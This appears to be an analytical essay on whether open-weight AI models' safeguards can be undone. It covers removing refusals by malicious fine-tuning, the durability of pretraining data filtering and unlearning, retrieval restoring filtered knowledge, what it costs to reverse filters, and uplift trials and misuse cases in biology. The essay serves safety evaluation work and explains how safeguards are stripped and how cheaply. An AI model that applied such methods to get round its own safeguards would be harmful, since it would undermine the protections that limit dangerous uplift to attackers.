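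The cybersecurity results support this explanation. The original model never refused in those tests, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time, so neither source of improvement was available. Training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. No version completed any of the longer simulated attacks without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed time and tools badly or gave up too early. Security training did little to fix these general weaknesses.

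Refusals can be harder to recognise in cybersecurity than in biology, though. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta's testers noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a strategy for a security challenge without carrying it out. They considered this a possible "soft refusal", which may have contributed to the model's score of zero on the hardest challenges. A scorer who looks only for explicit refusals would count such cases as inability.

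OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's knowledge before training it, by filtering out hazardous text and roughly halving the amount of data from several biology datasets. To check the effect of halving the data, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. The two models did about equally well on biology, though the comparison is rough because they may differ in other ways. The result is unsurprising, since a fact that appears in hundreds of documents will still appear in many of them after half are removed. Stricter filtering can do more, although AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that its effect on protein models did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

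OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. METR (2025), an outside evaluation group, reviewed the method but did not assess whether the model should be released.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models it compared with gpt-oss. As Wallace and colleagues point out, this underestimates what those models could do, so it probably makes gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was. However, a real attacker could have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, because the training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and restoring the filtered documents might have added more knowledge.

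Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models. Several releases could each add very little but together reach a dangerous level.

### Tests of newer open-weight models

The gpt-oss result is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. That put it ahead of GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity as of June 2026.

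The closest 2026 equivalent to OpenAI's test is Thinking Machines' test of Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights released in July. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. Thinking Machines reports that the altered versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models and provided no new uplift, and its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model added no material risk to what was already available.

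This test measures willingness much better than ability. Neither document describes specialist training like OpenAI's or gives scores for the altered versions. OpenAI's experience suggests that removing refusals would account for a good part of the effect in biology, but browsing also contributed, and Inkling's starting abilities were different. Inkling is also weaker than some other open models, and GLM-5.2 did better on most of the reasoning and coding tests in the company's own comparison. The result is reasonable support for releasing Inkling, but not for releasing its stronger competitors.

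Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion weights. In its May 2026 report, Meta assumes that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and says it intends to try fine-tuning in future evaluations. The assumption is hard to defend when anyone can download models that others have already altered. Fine-tuning is also getting easier for beginners, as GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues for biological models. Tse and colleagues consider worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release, because ordinary tests show only a lower bound on what a model can do.

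### Whether harmless data can add hazardous ability

Fine-tuning a model for legitimate work might accidentally make it more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues mention this possibility for general science and cybersecurity training but did not measure it in their experiments.

Some of the disclosure risk follows directly from dual use. To set a safety valve, an engineer needs to know that the P-7 pump cracks at 38 bar, and a saboteur could use the same figure to break the pump. The failure report that gives this figure contains no malicious text for a filter to find, and training on it adds a fact that is both useful and hazardous.

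It is less clear whether training on a field's ordinary literature also improves a model's knowledge of hazardous details that the literature omits. Thinking Machines hypothesizes that much dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and cannot easily work out. If so, training on harmless texts without those findings should add little to the model's hazardous knowledge. The company acknowledges that a capable model might still infer some of the missing information.

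The available results are mixed. OpenAI's cybersecurity training hardly improved performance even though it targeted the tested skill, so training on domain data does not always make a model more capable. In chemistry, however, researchers reported in January 2026 that fine-tuning open-weight models on harmless data had made them better at hazardous tasks. The results may differ because of what the models lacked. Training on a field can supply missing background knowledge, but OpenAI's model failed mainly for other reasons.

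A developer could check for this by removing refusals from both the original model and the fine-tuned one, then comparing their scores, since both might score near zero with refusals in place. The comparison would probably still miss hazardous facts learned from non-public data, like a company's most sensitive figures, because a public test such as WMDP has no questions about them. To test for those facts, the data's owner would have to write questions from its own documents.

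## Whether retrieval and fine-tuning restore knowledge that was filtered out

Refusals can fail, and the model still has the hazardous knowledge in its weights when they do, so some developers try to keep that knowledge out of the weights altogether. A model cannot recall a fact it never learned, however someone words the question or weakens the refusals. But retrieval and fine-tuning are meant to give a model knowledge it lacks, and they work just as well for knowledge that a developer deliberately left out.

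### Filtering and unlearning

Suppose Tarnwick's failure report leaks onto a public website. A developer gathering text for a new model could find the page and remove it from the data before training starts, which is called data filtering. If the developer finds the page only after pretraining, they could either retrain from scratch without it or use unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen the page.

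Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, distinguish exact from inexact unlearning. If D is the whole training text and F is the part to forget, exact unlearning guarantees that, for any set S of possible models,

P(training on D, then unlearning F, gives a model in S) = P(training on D without F gives a model in S)

The right-hand side describes a model whose developer perfectly filtered F out of the training data, so perfect filtering is the goal of unlearning. Inexact methods only approximate this result, but they use less compute or do less damage to the rest of the model.

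This definition comes from privacy, where the text to forget is a known set of records. It fits hazardous knowledge less well, because a developer who wants a model to lack knowledge of a subject usually cannot list every document from which the model learned about it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is the unlearning method researchers most often use for comparison. It pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random direction and is meant to preserve the activity on everything else. RMU and similar methods can lower test scores to near chance, but the effect rarely lasts. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (each one adjustment of the weights) or fewer can consistently undo existing methods.

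### Removed knowledge supplied in the context

Shumailov and colleagues argue that even exact unlearning cannot stop a model from using removed knowledge. They illustrate this with a small world built from six basic features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops.

Suppose a developer removes all knowledge of tigers from a model. The model must keep the concepts "big" and "striped" to represent zebras, and it still has the concept of a cat. A user can tell it that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove features such as "big" and "striped", and the model would lose some of its knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues call this reintroduction of removed knowledge "ununlearning".

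The tiger is an easy case because its definition consists entirely of information the model already has. But the model could at best estimate the P-7's failure pressure until somebody supplied the figure of 38 bar. Retrieval can supply either a definition that connects existing knowledge or a fact that the model could not work out by reasoning.

The paper does not test its argument experimentally, and the argument depends on how well a model can learn from its context. It concludes that a developer must also filter the model's inputs and outputs. That is possible for a closed model, but nobody can make the user of an open-weight model keep such filters running. A filter that refuses a particular request may also show a malicious user which information is important.

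### A language model trained without the texts

O'Brien and colleagues tested both fine-tuning and supplied documents on their 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* models, comparing the filtered models with an otherwise similar unfiltered one.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for keywords that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted biology topics. A document with fewer than two of these keywords passes immediately, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Because it runs on only these documents, the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

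The researchers tested a stronger and a weaker filter. The stronger one skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword list had flagged. The weaker one did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the final 50 billion it used the classifier to pick out the harmless flagged documents and keep them. Neither filter visibly reduced general ability. On questions where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

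O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on the 24,453 documents in two passes, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. They report that the models resisted up to this amount of training, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

Another test shows why filtering lasted longer than circuit breaking, the method that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject after pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. General encyclopedia text could hardly have taught specialised biology in so short a time, so the knowledge must still have been in the circuit-broken models' weights, where almost any further training could make it accessible again. A filtered model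 would first have to learn the facts from a new source.

The researchers also tried to reinforce the filter by having a language model rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then mixing the results into the training data. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real material later, but it often raised their test scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

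### The closed-book and open-book tests

To test whether supplying documents would restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The model being tested received only the question in the closed-book test, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book test.

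The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well on the open-book test because they could still read a scientific abstract. Circuit breaking also impaired the use of the passage, so combining it with filtering covered more kinds of attack than either method did alone.

None of the defences that the researchers tested, including the combination, worked when they both fine-tuned a model and gave it the documents. Their other results suggest this is because fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, the only defence that stopped the model from using a passage, and the passage then supplies the facts that the filter had kept out. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it and give it documents.

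The open-book test was easy by design. It shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a short abstract, but not that it could combine twenty papers or notice an error in one of them. Those tasks might require the background knowledge that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. How much a model helps that person depends on how difficult the material is, and these questions were too simple to measure that.

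The models were modest, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the biology part of WMDP. A stronger model might infer more of what the filter removed, or need fewer examples to learn it.

### How much a filter removes

A filter can also fail without being attacked if it leaves too much of the knowledge in place. OpenAI's reduction of its biology data had little visible effect on what its model could do, and an experiment at Anthropic had a fairly small effect.

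Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained language models on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code, maths or prose. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

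(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The calculation is reasonable, but the unfiltered model knew so little of the material that there was little to remove. The experiment therefore indicates that a filter can be selective, but does not show how effective it would be on a model that knew the subject well. Chen and colleagues left to future work the question of whether fine-tuning or supplied text could restore the filtered knowledge.

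They found that a filter's accuracy on test documents can be misleading. Of the classifiers they compared, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at separating harmful from harmless test documents written by a language model. But when they added a prompted classifier as a second stage in the real filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. This is probably because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

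Deleting whole documents is also imprecise, because a mostly harmless page may contain a few revealing sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They therefore removed individual tokens. They tested this with medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, on language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

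In the largest model, removing tokens worsened the prediction of medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a cut by a factor of about 30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, and one such model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Their ability in biology fell slightly, with no measurable loss in other subjects.

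A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when that subject was filtered out of its training data. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, the model with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. This is probably because it only had to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. However, the model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Token filtering and refusal training can therefore support each other, at least when the aim is to refuse an entire subject.

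The improvement with size may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses, or a few that a search tool adds to its context. Their largest model is tiny by current standards, so their results cannot rule this out.

### Fine-tuning a filtered language model

The factor of 7,000 measures how hard it is to learn medicine from text that contains almost none. Fine-tuning on medical papers avoids that difficulty, so the relevant measure is how many tokens of those papers the model needs. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, those trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as those treated with RMU, while those trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

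Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated this kind of test with a further defence. They filtered medical documents out of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, so that the model became worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers the models then needed to predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

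| Defence | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the larger model over twenty times as resistant as filtering alone did, and barely affected its prediction of general text. The model's answers on biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep, declined somewhat more than they did with filtering alone.

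The token counts are still small in absolute terms. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, about half the length of Tarnwick's maintenance reports. Even the strongest defence failed after about ten times the length of those reports.

The two studies measured different things, so the fact that the *Deep Ignorance* models were fine-tuned on 305 million tokens doesn't show that they are much more resistant. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a filtered model needed to predict medical prose as well as the unfiltered one. A model can make much of that progress by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular facts, which take far more repetition to learn.

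Glarou and Jaggi's own results support this explanation. They continued fine-tuning well after the suppressed models had caught up in predicting medical papers, but these models still did worse on medical questions than models with filtering alone. A claim that a safeguard withstands a certain number of tokens of fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the test used to decide when the safeguard had failed.

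The advantage of token filtering over document filtering also varied between experiments. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that restoring the knowledge took almost nine times as much fine-tuning after token filtering as after document filtering, but in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment it took only about twice as much. The models differed in size and the filters in strictness, so neither ratio reliably predicts the result for a large commercial model.

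### Protein and genome models

Biological sequence models work similarly to language models but process strings of letters representing parts of a protein or a piece of DNA. They predict missing or next letters, and scientists use them for tasks such as estimating how a mutation will change a protein. They cannot answer a question in English or read a failure report, so their results are evidence about filtering and fine-tuning in general but do not show what a chatbot would disclose.

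The most thorough study is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), which involved researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and filtered the training data in several ways. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the entries), while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%).

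Filtering did more damage in larger models. One test correlated the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions ranked the mutations perfectly. The table shows how much the correlation improved between the smallest and largest models.

| Proteins tested | Unfiltered models | Models trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
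| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size as much as the unfiltered models did, but on viral proteins they improved only about a third as much. This is close to what a developer would want from a filter. In smaller models, filtering had too small an effect on the mutation test to be statistically significant, because even the unfiltered models had learned little about viral proteins.

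Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for the model with 3 billion weights, cost between $47 and $79 in rented processor time. Fine-tuning also slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved performance on viral ones.

Larger models needed more computing and more training data to recover the filtered knowledge. They learned faster from each step but had more to regain. Among Glarou and Jaggi's language models with ordinary document filtering, however, the largest needed slightly fewer tokens than the smallest. It is therefore uncertain whether a filter on a much larger language model would be harder to undo, except that each token would take more computing to process.

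Fine-tuning on harmless, permitted data can also restore part of an ability that a filter suppressed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. On a second set of measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. But the unfiltered model also improved with this training and kept a clear lead. The filtered model probably improved because some of what a model learns about proteins applies to all of them.

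Two earlier studies tested Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had left the DNA of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on some of the excluded viruses. After less than one hour of fine-tuning on a single processor, the model could predict the DNA of a related species that was missing from the fine-tuning data about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had originally trained on.

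The improvement carried over poorly to more distant relatives. In one case, a much longer run reduced the model's uncertainty by about 20%, and in another there was no significant change. Maiwald and colleagues likewise found that filtering mostly affected the families of viruses that it removed. Restoring a particular ability therefore seems to require data fairly close to it.

Wei and colleagues also tested Evo 2's predictions about mutations. Fine-tuning for 28.9 processor-hours raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose training data had included such viruses. Without fine-tuning Evo 2, the researchers reached 0.159 with a simple statistical model that used its internal activity instead of its output. They conclude that Evo 2 already contained relevant knowledge despite the filter.

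That conclusion needs some caution because much of the 0.159 may come from the examples used to fit the statistical model. When Wei and colleagues applied the same method to Llama, a language model not trained on DNA sequences, Llama reached about two-thirds of Evo 2's result. The correlations are also low in absolute terms, and Wei and colleagues do not consider Evo 2 readily exploitable.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes excluded from its training data. Maiwald and colleagues report that this improved some of its dual-use abilities. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, however, nobody could tell whether fine-tuning had restored everything lost to filtering. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training matched pairs of models.

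### Why a resistant filter can be cheap to undo

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available. O'Brien and colleagues' four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two processors, so one full run needs close to 10 processor-hours, or about $50 at a rental price of $5 an hour. Maiwald and colleagues treat the 10,000 steps as the most that recovery would take, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present the same number as the amount of training that their models withstood.

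Filtering can fairly be called both "resistant" to fine-tuning and "cheap" to undo, because "resistant" is relative to other safeguards and "cheap" is relative to an attacker's budget. At $50 for 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, undoing a safeguard that fails after 100 steps costs 50 cents. A filter that lasts a hundred times longer is a real technical advance, but undoing it still costs only $50.

Restoring the knowledge takes far less training than pretraining did because the filter leaves nearly everything else in place. The model already knows grammar and general science and can read technical prose, so it needs to learn only what was filtered out. The 305 million tokens of fine-tuning amount to 0.06% of the 550 billion in the original training. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, processing the 2.09 million tokens for the strongest defence in *DETER* would cost about 4 cents.

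The cost of processing a given number of tokens rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a model ten times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' would cost about $500. That would deter some casual users, but hardly a group with serious intentions.

O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 fine-tuning steps "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. They reason that anyone who can run a hundred steps already has the hardware, software and skill to run thousands more. They think good training data could be harder to obtain.

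The full cost of undoing a filter has three parts:

cost = data + expertise + (number of tokens × computing cost per token)

Published comparisons of safeguards mostly measure the last part. A lack of expertise still stops some people, as Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge, but it is becoming less of an obstacle. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI agents increasingly do the engineering for people who could not do it themselves. If so, safeguards can withstand more training steps every year without becoming harder for a person to remove.

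The cost of data varies much more. O'Brien and colleagues infer from the cost of producing WMDP's questions and documents that a good fine-tuning dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert time. Data on truly dangerous subjects might be harder still to assemble, because few people know enough to recognise and check it. These are rough guesses, because the WMDP budget also paid for writing and reviewing test questions, which an attacker would not need, and nobody has measured how well a cheaper, messier dataset would work. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the text their filter removed, because it would have been a ready-made training set.

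For protein models, this obstacle hardly exists at present. Most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably left the cost of finding them out of their estimate. GovAI concludes that, in general, when the data is public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters an attacker but does not block one. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to their training data. Their finding that models learn little about a viral family without data from that family makes controlling the data look more promising, but this would not affect sequences that people have already copied.

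The barrier is strongest for non-public data, and the developer doesn't need a filter to create it. Tarnwick's reports were never in anyone's pretraining text, so no model has learned the P-7's failure pressure, just as if a perfect filter had removed it. That protection lasts only while the company keeps the reports private. Someone who obtains the failure report can put it in a model's context and ask about it immediately, without any training. Fine-tuning is worth the extra work mainly when the missing ability depends on thousands of documents or sequences and no single page contains the answer.

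## Whether the added knowledge makes serious harm more likely

A model that discloses a hazardous fact does not necessarily make an attack more likely. The person asking might have found the fact elsewhere, or might be unable to do anything with it. Marginal uplift is how much more a person can do with a system than with what they could otherwise use:

marginal uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success with the best alternative)

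A person's best alternative to the system might be a search engine, a textbook, a knowledgeable colleague or another company's model. Because people have different alternatives, the same system can give one person a lot of uplift and another none.

### From disclosure to harm

The argument that retrieval or fine-tuning makes serious harm more likely has three premises about a person who already wants to cause it:

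1. The system supplies something that the person could not otherwise get or use.
2. The lack of it was holding the person back.
3. The person can act on it.

To crack a P-7, a saboteur needs to know its failure pressure, reach the pump and override its safety valve. Suppose the chances of managing these steps are independent, at 10%, 50% and 2%. The plan then has a 0.1% chance of success. If Tarnwick's assistant tells anyone who asks that the casing cracks at 38 bar, the chance of knowing the failure pressure might rise to 90%. Success would then be nine times as likely, but its chance would still be only 0.9%. The disclosure doesn't help a saboteur who has no way of reaching the pump, or a former Tarnwick engineer who remembers the figure.

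An increase of 0.8 percentage points would be a nuisance if the result were a cracked pump, but very serious if it were an attack that could kill thousands of people. This is partly why people who agree about the evidence on uplift can still disagree about how much risk it implies.

### Searching without a model

The main objection is to the first premise. Anyone who can search a corpus with a model could also search it without one, so retrieval doesn't give them access to any new documents. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for public text.

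The replies all concern using documents rather than getting them. A model can pick out the few papers, among thousands, that a beginner needs but would not recognise. It can explain a passage that assumes years of training. Unlike a paper, it can also answer questions about a failed attempt and help work out what went wrong.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested whether models help people who already have the internet. It gave 57 biology novices difficult computer-based tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. With models from 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with the models was about three and a half times as high as without them. The table shows average scores out of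 100 on some of the tasks.

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| A coding task in biology | 16.7 | 77.8 | not reported |
| A long virology task, with the key paper supplied | 58.2 | 53.4 | not reported |

The last row is the most relevant to the objection. It covers the only one of the eight sets of tasks in which models did not help, which was also the only one in which the researchers gave both groups the paper they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this changed the task from searching for information to reading it. If so, the result supports the objection for people who already have the right document. It also supports the reply about selection, because much of the models' benefit on the other tasks may have come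 from finding the right information.

This result is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task, and some models refused to help. The models also did not receive the paper automatically, so this was not a test of RAG.

The reply about troubleshooting also has some support. Participants most often named explanations (35%) and finding information (25%) as the most useful help, and only 12% named error detection. But when another model analysed their written answers, the clearest difference was that major errors were corrected more often with models, by 37 percentage points. Participants may not have noticed what helped them most. They also used the models imperfectly, since the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them.

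### Novices in a laboratory

That study took place entirely on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit carries over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from three companies. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that stood in for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and the models ran without the companies' safety classifiers.

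In the group with models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly wider and significant. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

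The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. So few participants finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with models making completion anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect therefore seems unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025, but a moderate effect remains plausible.

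For retrieval and fine-tuning, the reasons participants failed matter more than the main result. Some of the difficulty was in manual and visual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. A better corpus would do little to help with that. But in the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

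Those errors are failures of knowledge that a good specialist corpus or specialist training might fix. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology systems, such as Biomni Lab, already make fewer such mistakes. The trial is therefore better evidence about general chatbots than about a model connected to a working laboratory's own protocols.

One of the trial's designers, writing for METR (2026), adds that trials may underestimate what models make possible, because participants need time to learn to use them well. For example, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image of their work. The designer also reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. That was reasonable in early 2026, but four new frontier models came out during the trial alone.

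No published laboratory trial of similar size appears to have used a 2026 model. The closest later evidence comes from written plans. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. PhD-level biologists with a model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully viable. This suggests that stronger models help experts write considerably better plans. The comparison was with web search, so it does not measure what private documents would add, and nobody tried to carry out the plans.

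### Four kinds of access

The objection about searching without a model holds to different degrees depending on who has the documents already.

The argument that the added knowledge makes little difference is strongest for a novice with a public corpus. The novice could read everything in it without the model, and the evidence so far suggests that a model helps much more with written tasks than with laboratory work. But agents may do more than find and explain documents. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that they may increasingly be able to reproduce some functions of restricted biological tools from public papers, datasets and software. A novice could not do that by reading the same papers. The Forum, an industry body, presents this as something agents may become able to do, not as a measured effect on novices.

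The case is more mixed for employees with authorised access to private documents. The engineer who wrote Tarnwick's failure report learns nothing when the assistant repeats it. But an accountant may be allowed to open the report without knowing it exists, and an agent could find it and connect it with the repair logs in seconds. The objection therefore holds for documents that employees know and understand, but not for everything they are allowed to read. If Tarnwick fine-tunes a model on all its files, the accountant may also get facts from files they are not allowed to open. Employees often have the skill and physical access that the third premise requires, so even a small gain in information could matter.

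The objection fails for an outsider who reaches the company's assistant, because they cannot search the reports without it and could only guess the failure pressure without the reports. The assistant's refusals would be poor protection, since models often repeat harmful answers that their documents contain. But this establishes only the first premise. Many company secrets would help a competitor but not an attacker, and an outsider who learns that the failure pressure is 38 bar still has to get to the pump. Tarnwick can also record the questions and cut off access.

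Once somebody releases weights trained on the reports, anyone can question the model as often as they like, and can remove its refusals first. The uplift is still limited, because the user has to know what to ask about and has no report to check the answers against. Someone who receives three different pressures in ten attempts has learned less than someone who reads the report. If the reports themselves have leaked, the weights offer only the help that a model gives with any public corpus.

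### Experts with their own data

The trials mostly concern novices, but the misuse that providers have found in biology mostly involves trained scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that could support weapons development:

- A platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. One request was for help with a grant application to study changes that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible.
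- A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals.
- A customer of an access reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, in about an hour.
- A researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

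All five have possible medical uses, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It considers the cases evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, but not evidence that Claude has made a biological attack imminent. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

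These researchers already had training, institutions and in some cases apparently the virus samples, so the models provided labour rather than missing facts. In the bird flu case, the company's classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models, and the company estimates that the help was limited and mainly clerical, such as data analysis and study design. The grant application written in an hour suggests that a stronger model saves more labour, although it doesn't show that the same is true of experiments.

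The cases also show that private data can reach a model without a leak from the model's operator. The bird flu researcher asked for help with results from the laboratory's own work. Such a user adds non-public facts to the model's general scientific skill, and filtering the model's training data could not prevent this. A state weapons programme could supply its own data in the same way. An Anthropic post about its biology safeguards cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

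An example from conventional weapons shows how troubleshooting might help people who already have the hardware. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

These cases do not measure marginal uplift, because the company chose them for being notable, estimated the uplift itself and had no comparison group. There were also good alternatives to Claude. In the first case, the platform's developer used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so a refusal may have hindered the researchers little. The cases are stronger evidence about who wants such help than about how much difference it makes.

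### Developers' own thresholds

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. The lower, CB-1, covers help with making known weapons, and the higher, CB-2, covers help with novel ones. An outside review by MCNAIR describes CB-2 as the point at which a model would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed for a novel weapon. In terms of the three premises, the CB-1 risk depends on whether people are held back by not knowing existing methods, and the CB-2 risk on whether they are held back by a shortage of experts.

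During 2026, Anthropic treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, with varying confidence. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than before, and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Those weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce experts.

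In November Anthropic again judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but doubts that the tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable, with extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

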